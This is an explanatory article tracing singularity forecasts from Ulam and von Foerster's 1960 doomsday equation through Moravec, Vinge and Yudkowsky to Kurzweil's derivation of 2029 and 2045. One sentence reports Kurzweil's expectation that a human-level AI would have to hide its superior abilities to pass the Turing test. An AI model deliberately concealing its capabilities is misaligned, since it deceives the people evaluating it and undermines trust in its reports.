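# Forecasts of the technological singularity: how the dates have moved and what energy limits add

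## What a singularity forecast claims and what it is built from

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, changes so fast or so deeply that life afterwards is hard to foresee. Writers have put dates on it since about 1960. The best-known date is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave in a 2005 book. He repeated it as "around 2045" in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He gave the same year in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

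Forecasters use "singularity" for different events, so even in 2046 people may not agree on whether a forecast of 2045 was right. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. But on another podcast, released on December 6, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He may have been speaking loosely, but nobody has a test that could settle which remark was right, because the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

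### Which event the date is for

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in use, and forecasters regularly attach dates to four of them.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change along with it. A second meaning is an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He described a feedback loop in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. A third meaning is superintelligence, the arrival of AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whatever happens afterwards. A fourth is growth without limit, in which some quantity goes to infinity at a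 finite date. Sandberg remarks that hardly anyone finds this plausible, but it can give very exact dates because the formula includes the year in which the quantity becomes infinite.

The other five meanings are self-improving technology, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to a new form of organization, a crisis of complexity, and the midpoint of a curve that later levels off. They mostly describe a cause or a consequence, and their dates come from one of the four.

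A forecaster can expect one of the four events without expecting the others. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued that runaway growth was improbable. This is a forecast of a singularity by roughly 2046 to 2056 if the word means superhuman AI, but not if it means runaway growth.

Forecasts also differ on who becomes superintelligent. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts share three elements (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) but describe two very different scenarios, one with superintelligent machines and one with enhanced people. Kurzweil's is the second, in which humans merge with AI and extend their minds many millions of times over. If self-improving AI took off in 2035 but left human brains as they were, many forecasters would say that the singularity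 had come ten years before Kurzweil's date, although by his definition it would not have come yet.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the singularity is a moment or an era. Eden found accounts in which it lasts from a few hours to several decades. Kurzweil's 2005 definition, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes "a future period", but its date is a single year.

### Human-level AI comes with its own date

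Kurzweil's second famous date is 2029, when he expects human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. His measure is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a human. Alan Turing left the procedure open, so Kurzweil relies on the strict rules he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on for a bet. Kurzweil expects that by the time an AI passes, it will exceed the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this, because solving any math problem instantly, for example, would reveal that it is a machine.

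That leaves 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. Kurzweil expects computing to keep growing during those years, and brains to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s. Good's argument allows a much shorter gap, since the explosion starts as soon as a machine can design better machines than its designers can. The length of the gap is therefore a separate forecast of how fast AI advances once it matches people, and human-level AI in 2029 would be only weak evidence for a singularity in 2045.

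The same distinction matters for energy, because a shortage of electricity might delay human-level AI, or it might leave that date unchanged and limit the growth that is supposed to follow.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Most dated forecasts extend a growth curve beyond the data, and they use one of three shapes.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the formula reaches infinity in year ten. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

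The difference lies in how existing knowledge affects its own growth. Sandberg discusses a simple rule, X′ = g·X^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its growth rate, and g is a constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. If φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. The logistic curve follows a different rule, X′ = r·(K − X)·X, where r is a constant, K is the ceiling, and the term (K − X) shrinks toward zero as X approaches K.

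All three curves in the table below start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 10 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | no value |
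| 50 | 9.66 | 148.41 | no value |

After two years all three values lie within 3 percent of one another, which is less than the error in most historical data. The hyperbola soon pulls away, but the other two stay close for much longer. In year ten the logistic curve is only 7 percent below the exponential, even though it has reached a quarter of its ceiling. An observer with ten years of slightly noisy measurements could rule out the hyperbola but could not tell whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. By year 50 the exponential is fifteen times as high as the logistic curve.

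The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology, and fitted a logistic curve that put the present about halfway along. But Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg, who recounts the dispute, distrusts such lists in general because people remember recent events better, can pick the points that suit them, and are more likely to try curves that contain a singularity if they believe in one. Several authors found that world population closely followed a hyperbola, but it has not done so since 1970.

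An infinity in a formula does not necessarily invalidate the forecast. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying, and suggests reading it as a sign that some other factor will take over near that date. Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and denies that rates of change will become infinite, so his forecast does not require this defense. His law of accelerating returns claims that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate itself rises, which gives a curve steeper than a plain exponential but finite in every year.

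A less obvious problem is that exponential curves have no special point. They rise by the same percentage each year, and the apparent bend moves when someone redraws the graph with a different vertical scale. Kurzweil writes that in the early 2020s "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but the curve has no such part. Walsh similarly points out that exponential growth in intelligence would be a straight line if researchers measured intelligence on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster therefore needs something besides the curve to set a date.

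### The four inputs of a dated forecast

A complete singularity forecast needs a threshold, the level at which the forecaster expects the event to happen. It also needs a trend that will reach the threshold, a rule linking the threshold to the event, and an assumption about what could interrupt the trend.

If the trend is exponential, the trend and the threshold give a date by simple arithmetic:

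years to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Kurzweil estimates that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a threshold 1,000 times above today's level is ten doublings away, or about 13 years, and a threshold a million times above it is about 27 years away. Forecasters can therefore disagree widely about how much computing a mind requires and still publish dates in the same few decades. An error in the doubling time matters more. If the doubling time is 24 months instead of 16, the two waits become 20 and 40 years.

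Thresholds are often hard to justify. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the reasoning behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. In this reconstruction, the threshold is reached when the computing hardware produced in a year is a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption would require that much hardware, since by Kurzweil's own numbers a year's output would already match all human brains in the early 2030s.

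A forecast depends most on its linking rule, which usually has the least evidence behind it. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software to be a mind, so a forecast based on hardware needs a reason to expect that software on time. Kurzweil's reason was that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts objected that his argument never expresses this progress in years, which leaves no way to check that the software keeps pace.

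Kurzweil assumes that when transistors reach their physical limits, new technologies will replace them and continue the trend. A lack of money, a lack of electricity, or a deliberate decision to slow down could also interrupt it. A slowdown has already been proposed. Sanders reports that Altman said in the December podcast that the world would need limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself.

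### Units of computing, power and energy

Kurzweil measures computing speed in computations per second (cps). Modern sources mostly use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. The two units are close but not identical. FLOP without "per second" means the total number of operations a job takes, such as training an AI model.

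Electricity is also measured both as a rate and as an amount, and newspapers often confuse the two. Power is the rate, in watts, and energy is the amount, in watt-hours, found by multiplying power by time. A data center that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) of energy. Sandberg estimates in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that general-purpose computers use about one petawatt-hour (1,000 terawatt-hours) a year, which comes to an average power of 114 gigawatts. A country can produce plenty of energy over a year and still lack the power, at a given place and hour, to switch on one more data center.

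One watt is one joule per second, so computing speed in operations per second equals power in watts multiplied by efficiency in operations per joule. At a trillion operations per joule, one gigawatt supports 10²¹ operations per second. Doubling chip efficiency raises speed as much as doubling the power supply, so a fixed power supply stops computing speed from growing only if efficiency also stops improving.

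How much energy a singularity would need depends on which event the forecaster means. Sandberg argues that accelerating change could even coincide with falling energy use if efficiency rose fast enough. The requirement for an intelligence explosion is unknown, since the decisive step might be a clever idea or an enormous computation. The answer is firm only for growth without limit, because nothing that needs energy, space or cooling can grow exponentially forever.

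### What a median forecast means

Many newer forecasts give probabilities, and the usual headline figure is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance. According to the encyclopedia site EncycloSearch, four polls of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 suggested 50 percent confidence in human-level AI by 2040 to 2050.

A forecaster who gives a median date thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. The median need not be the most likely single year, which often falls earlier when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. It also doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2060, and another gives it 35 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and only 65 percent by 2100. Both have a median of 2045, but the first is fairly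 sure of the period, while the second thinks the event may be close and also that it may not happen this century.

For the same reason, a single outcome cannot refute a median. If human-level AI arrived in 2031, both forecasters could fairly say that they had allowed for it. Showing who had judged better would take many forecasts, or the full set of probabilities behind each one. Kurzweil took his 2045 date from a trend and gave no probability for it, so it would be easier to score than a median if people agreed on what counted as the event.

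## Dates proposed before Kurzweil, 1958 to 1998

The first use of "singularity" in this subject did not include a date. In 1958 the American Mathematical Society published Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

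This is one sentence in a long article. It does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann wrote that industry had always been able to expand into more land and larger political units, but he thought this margin of safety had run out. Ulam thought von Neumann had forecast the Second World War well, but added that he then expected another calamity almost immediately, which never came.

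Half a century earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had started from the rate at which coal output doubled and extended the same law to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

### Von Foerster's equation

The first date to come out of a fitted formula had nothing to do with machines. In November 1960 the journal *Science* printed a paper by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

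N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity.

The finite date follows from an assumption about how people affect one another. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so a larger population usually grows at a lower percentage rate. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people, who can communicate and form coalitions, do better against nature as their numbers rise. In the simplest version the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so the number of people added each year is proportional to N²:

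dN/dt = N² ÷ C

Dividing both sides of the equation by N² shows that 1/N falls by 1/C every year. It therefore reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, at a date that can be calculated. That date is C/N years away, where N is the current population. With C at 180 billion, a world of 2 billion people has 90 years left, and a world of 4 billion has 45. Each doubling of the population therefore takes half the remaining time. The fitted exponent is 0.99, so this simple version, which uses 1, gives nearly the same curve.

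The paper's title gives the date as Friday, November 13, 2026. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. The fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The predicted day passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive, a figure from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The table compares the formula's results with rounded United Nations estimates.

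| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, real (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, real (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The formula was about 12 percent too high in 2000 and more than three times too high in 2020.

### When and why the fit broke

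Published dates for the break from hyperbolic growth range from about 1950 to after 2000. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, puts it at about 1950. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, favor the early 1970s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that the data depart from the curve after 2000.

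Much of the disagreement disappears when population totals and growth rates are considered separately. For decades the formula's totals were too low. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the formula's figure at the halfway point in 1994. The formula later overtook it, and around the crossing the two totals matched almost perfectly, so the equation looked as good as ever. But the formula requires the growth rate to rise every year, while the real rate peaked in the 1960s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. By 1994 the formula required twice the actual growth. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure about twenty years late.

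To explain the break, we need to know why growth followed N². Korotayev and Malkov doubt the coalition explanation because the people of Tasmania and Central Asia were not working together in the year 1000. They prefer the economist Michael Kremer's account. In it, technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows as fast as technology does. Each person has some chance of inventing something, so technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people. If population rises from 10 million to 100 million, the percentage rate rises tenfold and applies to ten times as many people, so a hundred times as many are added each year.

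This loop runs only as long as better technology leads to more people. From the 1960s on, families that could have fed more children had fewer. According to Gibbs, Cohen complained that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That's a little unfair, because the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. The paper missed that this could happen without a world control mechanism.

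It is unclear how seriously von Foerster took his own date. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that nobody can project a self-regulating system from its past and that people should act on population growth. MacEachern went through his papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) and found that von Foerster, a former magician, never admitted to joking. He defended the article in print and once wrote a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke. The article's subtitle is conditional, stating that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. Korotayev and Malkov take this as a proof that the old pattern had to end before 2026, and on that reading the paper was right.

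Some of von Foerster and colleagues' arguments are weaker than their paper's reputation suggests. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko, with better historical data, finds two laws of population growth rather than the single one these predictions suggest. Until about 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. The speed of growth then roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. With these figures, Elizabeth I's prediction would have been wrong by eleven centuries.

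### Later hyperbolas and their dates

Korotayev and Malkov unintentionally show that a good fit is weak evidence for the date. They took estimates of world population and world economic output (GDP) from the year 1 to 1973 and fitted two curves to each, a simple hyperbola and a version in which the time left until that date is squared. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit.

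| Data | Curve | Year of infinity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | simple hyperbola | 1987 | 0.9956 |
| World GDP | squared hyperbola | 2005 | 0.9986 |
| World population | simple hyperbola | 2014 | 0.9991 |
| World population | squared hyperbola | 2065 | 0.9963 |

All four curves explain more than 99.5 percent of the variation in the past data, yet their dates span 78 years. Korotayev and Malkov calculated an exact day for the best GDP curve, Saturday, July 23, 2005, as the 1960 paper had done for its own forecast. They did not expect anything to happen that day because they knew the pattern had ended in the 1970s.

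In 2001 the physicists Johansen and Sornette proposed a later date in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They found that population and economic data were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the singularity as an abrupt change to a new regime, which they thought had already begun because population growth had peaked in 1970. Yakovenko notes that the population data fixed the year only loosely. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and a modest change in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14, let them fit all three.

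Yakovenko's own fit to the years 1700 to 2000 gives a date of 2030. He expects population to peak that year at 8.23 billion. TechSpot reports 8.3 billion for October 2026, which is already above his peak, but Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations' figures.

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev later turned from population to lists of turning points in cosmic and human history. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* he showed that the events in Kurzweil's 2005 book fit a hyperbola with its singularity around 2029. Kurzweil did not know this formula. In later slides Korotayev (2022) gave 2027 for a similar curve and argued that the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which change slows. The fit cannot show whether the singularity marks a takeoff or the start of a long slowdown.

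*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by the economist David Roodman, tried to quantify the uncertainty in such forecasts by fitting a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In half of the model's simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047. Growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted, and Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, such as limited natural resources.

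Of these years, 1987, 2005, 2014 and 2026 have passed without the predicted infinity. The others have not been ruled out, but population growth would have to speed up after slowing for more than fifty years, and an economic singularity would need a new source of acceleration. Intelligent machines are the source usually proposed.

### Dates for machine intelligence

Before 1999, five writers proposed dates for machine intelligence itself: I. J. Good, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

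| Forecast | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | machine far beyond any human intellect | by 2000 | lapsed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | "infinity point" | some years after human-level AI | open |
| Moravec, 1988 | hardware equal to a brain, in a $10 million supercomputer | 2010 | met |
| Moravec, 1988 | the same in a $1,000 computer | 2030 | revised in 1998 |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
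| Yudkowsky, 1996 | computers match the brain's raw power | 2021 | disowned |
| Moravec, 1998 | hardware equal to a brain, in cheap machines | 2020s | open |

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which has proved a good prediction, but he based the date on judgment rather than a trend. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event only somewhat above half is not far wrong if it fails to occur. Good's more lasting contribution was his argument for an intelligence explosion, which does not include a date.

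Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning from data, wrote the explosion down as equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). Sandberg's overview of singularity models gives them in a compact form. Let C be the size of the research community, counting machines as researchers, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. If society spends a constant amount R on machines each year, the community grows by R·x. Research in turn makes computing cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers:

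dC/dt = R·x  and  (dx/dt) ÷ x = A·C

where A is a constant. Combining the two gives

dC/dt = (A/2)·C² + a constant

For a large community, this is the same as von Foerster's equation, with researchers in place of people. It reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. He expected only a very large increase before some limit took over, not a literal infinity.

Kremer's population loop broke because richer families had fewer children. Family size does not matter in Solomonoff's loop, because the new researchers are machines that somebody buys. The loop can still break if the money runs out, or if each improvement takes more research than the last, in which case A falls. The model counts time from the point when machines can do research at a human level, so it gives no calendar year without a separate forecast of when that will happen.

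Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out the missing year from hardware. He knew from his work on robot vision that detecting edges and motion as well as the human retina does takes about a billion operations per second. In *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled this up to 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the whole brain, which he expected in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

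Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which raised the requirement tenfold, to 10¹⁴. He still moved the date for a personal computer that could meet it earlier, to the 2020s, because computing power per dollar was doubling about every year in the 1990s. At the two-year doubling time common in earlier decades, the higher requirement would have delayed that computer by six or seven years, since a tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings.

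His dates for robots with human intelligence hardly changed. In 1988 he expected them to be common within fifty years, so by 2038, and his book *Robot*, from the end of the 1990s, put their arrival around 2040. He dated the robots later than the hardware to allow time for software, and the supercomputer forecast suggests that he needed to. In 2008 an IBM machine passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundred times his original figure for the brain, but nobody knew how to write software that would make it think.

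Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable, although he wrote then that the process behind it "cannot yet be predicted". In the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". The science writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

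Vinge had good reason to be careful, because thirty years from 1993 is 2023, and his range extends to 2030. He was right that the singularity would not arrive before the range began. He repeated the 2030 limit in 2008 and died in 2024, and four years of the range remain. Vinge also said that one sign he was wrong would be hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s. The clock speeds of single processors did stall around 2004, but chip designers kept total performance rising by putting more processors on each chip.

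Yudkowsky wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) when he was 17. He used the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw power to calculate that computers would match that power in 2021. He then assumed that computers would take over the research. If computing speed doubles after every two years of their work, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to four years, so computing speed would become infinite in 2025.

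The argument assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. A chip factory takes as long to build however fast its designers think, and if every doubling needs even one month of construction, growth is fast and exponential but never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky dropped the forecast long before 2021. He labeled the essay obsolete on his website and asked readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person whose opinions he did not share.

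## How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gets his dates much as Moravec did, by estimating the brain's computing power and working out when cheap computers will reach it. Kurzweil adds what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a reason to expect the trend to continue for decades, and even to speed up, whatever happens to silicon chips.

### The law and the evidence for it

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from the fact that people use each generation of tools to make the next. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design them on other computers and build them in automated factories. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that this feedback makes technology improve exponentially. He also argued that success attracts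 money, which increases the rate of exponential growth. He regards biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he expects inventors to switch to a new method whenever the old one stalls, in this case to three-dimensional circuits. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the result "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which add up to continuous exponential growth.

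Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through four changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits, which is good support for the claim that it does not depend on any one of them.

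The evidence that the rate keeps rising is weaker, since it consists of only two changes in the doubling time. Kurzweil had offered a more ordinary explanation for them in his 1999 book. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit on a chip, but designers made little use of the extra transistors until the 1990s, when they used them to run several calculations at once. If that explains the speedup, the doubling time should stop shrinking at about a year.

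Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also charted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, on two logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, and did so again when he combined fifteen lists by different authors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chart counts time back from the present. If each gap is half the time that remains until today, the points form a perfect straight line and the gaps shrink to nothing today, whenever "today" is. A historian in 1900 who also remembered recent events best could have drawn the same line and found a singularity in 1900.

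Kurzweil expected the rate of progress to double every decade, giving the twenty-first century roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. You get this figure if you apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is just under 15,000 years.

Kurzweil also extends the law back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. Fisher and Severini call this view teleological, meaning it gives history a built-in purpose, and report that critics often accuse him of religious argument. He derives both dates from the price of computing and an estimate of how long the software will take to develop, so they do not depend on this view.

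### The model behind the law

Kurzweil included a small mathematical model of why computing speeds up. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing each year. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

V = c₁·W  and  dW/dt = c₂·N·V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If spending is constant, V grows in proportion to itself, which is a plain exponential. If spending grows exponentially as e^(nt), the solution is

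V = V₀·exp[(k/n)·(e^(nt) − 1)]

where V₀ is the starting value and k is c₁·c₂. This is an exponential inside an exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil made a slip in the algebra, and his own last line has t² in the exponent, but his assumptions do lead to the double exponential he wanted.

The model makes the percentage growth rate of V proportional to spending, which does not fit the history of computing. Kurzweil writes that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Spending must have risen at least a thousandfold, yet the doubling time fell only from three years to one. Each improvement evidently cost far more than the last, as in the version of Solomonoff's loop that breaks. If that pattern continues, growth will slow once spending stops rising.

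### From a fifty-year range to 2029

Kurzweil's first forecast of human-level AI was a wide range. In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he distinguished four levels of success. At the lowest, computers arguably pass narrow tests in single fields such as chess or medical diagnosis. At the highest, which he expected "sometime between 2020 and 2070", no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass the full test. He gave no assurance that he would do better than Turing, who had predicted success by 2000.

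Two years later, Kurzweil (1992) estimated the hardware needed to match the brain. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. The Ricoh RN100, a computer built to imitate neurons, was about 150 million times slower. He assumed that the number of circuits and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so total power would quadruple in that time. At that pace, a personal machine would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019.

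Three months later Kurzweil gave 2019 as the date for the brain's processing power as well. In *The virtual book revisited*, he added that he should have said 2020 "so as not to imply such precision". He was also considering an earlier date, because Toshiba had just introduced a neural computer about 15 times faster than Ricoh's.

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil slowed the pace to one doubling a year. He started from the 2 billion connection calculations per second that $2,000 worth of neural chips could do in 1997. Twenty-three doublings bring this to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2020. This moved his date for matching the brain's speed from 2012 to 2020, the round number he had already chosen.

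Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the 49 machines in 2001 and took four more dates from it:

| Computing power | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| one human brain (2 × 10¹⁶ cps) | $1,000 | 2023 |
| one human brain | one cent | 2037 |
| all human brains (2 × 10²⁶ cps) | $1,000 | 2049 |
| all human brains | one cent | 2059 |

The same essay still gives "by around 2020" as the date when personal computers would match the brain. In 2005 Kurzweil reconciled the two kinds of date. He now expected an ordinary personal computer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025, but thought people could reach that speed by about 2020 with two shortcuts. Chips designed for one repetitive job would give a thousand times more computing for the money, and borrowing idle computers over the internet would add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

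Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, which puts human-level AI at around 2030. He was already using the date 2029 before he made this argument. His 1999 book looks ahead to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and his bet with Kapor, whose rules date from 2002, also has 2029 as its deadline. The forecast is for the end of the 2020s, and the exact year is probably 2029 because the book came out thirty years earlier.

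### How much computing a brain needs

In 2005 Kurzweil used a new method to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. He looked for software that does the same job as a small part of the brain, estimated how much computing it needs, and scaled that amount up to the whole brain.

| Part of the brain | Computing needed (cps) | Basis for scaling up | Whole brain (cps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| image processing in the retina (Moravec) | 10⁹ | the brain weighs 75,000 times as much | about 10¹⁴ |
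| locating sounds (Lloyd Watts) | 10¹¹ | the region has at least 0.1 percent of the neurons | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10⁸ | the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | about 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ cps to be safe, which is close to the figure he had used since 1992. He thought copying a particular person's mind would take more computation, since it might require simulating the chemistry of each connection. At 10¹⁶ signals crossing the connections per second and about 1,000 calculations per signal, this would take 10¹⁹ cps, which he treats as an upper limit.

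Kurzweil took the agreement among the three estimates as a sign that they were about right. But all three were based on regions that handle sight, sound or movement, whose work engineers understood well enough to program. Nobody could make the same estimate for the parts of the brain that plan or reason, because nobody knew what the program should do. Those parts might need much more or much less computing per neuron.

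### The calculation that gave 2045

Kurzweil set the date in two steps. In the early 2030s, he expected, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps. The world would spend a trillion (10¹²) dollars a year on computing, up from somewhat more than $100 billion when he wrote. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's purchases would add

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps.

He put all human brains together at the same figure, 10 billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each.

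Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, equal to the capacity of all human brains. With annual spending still at a trillion dollars, a year's purchases would total 10³⁵ cps, a billion times that capacity. All the growth from the previous step comes from cheaper computing.

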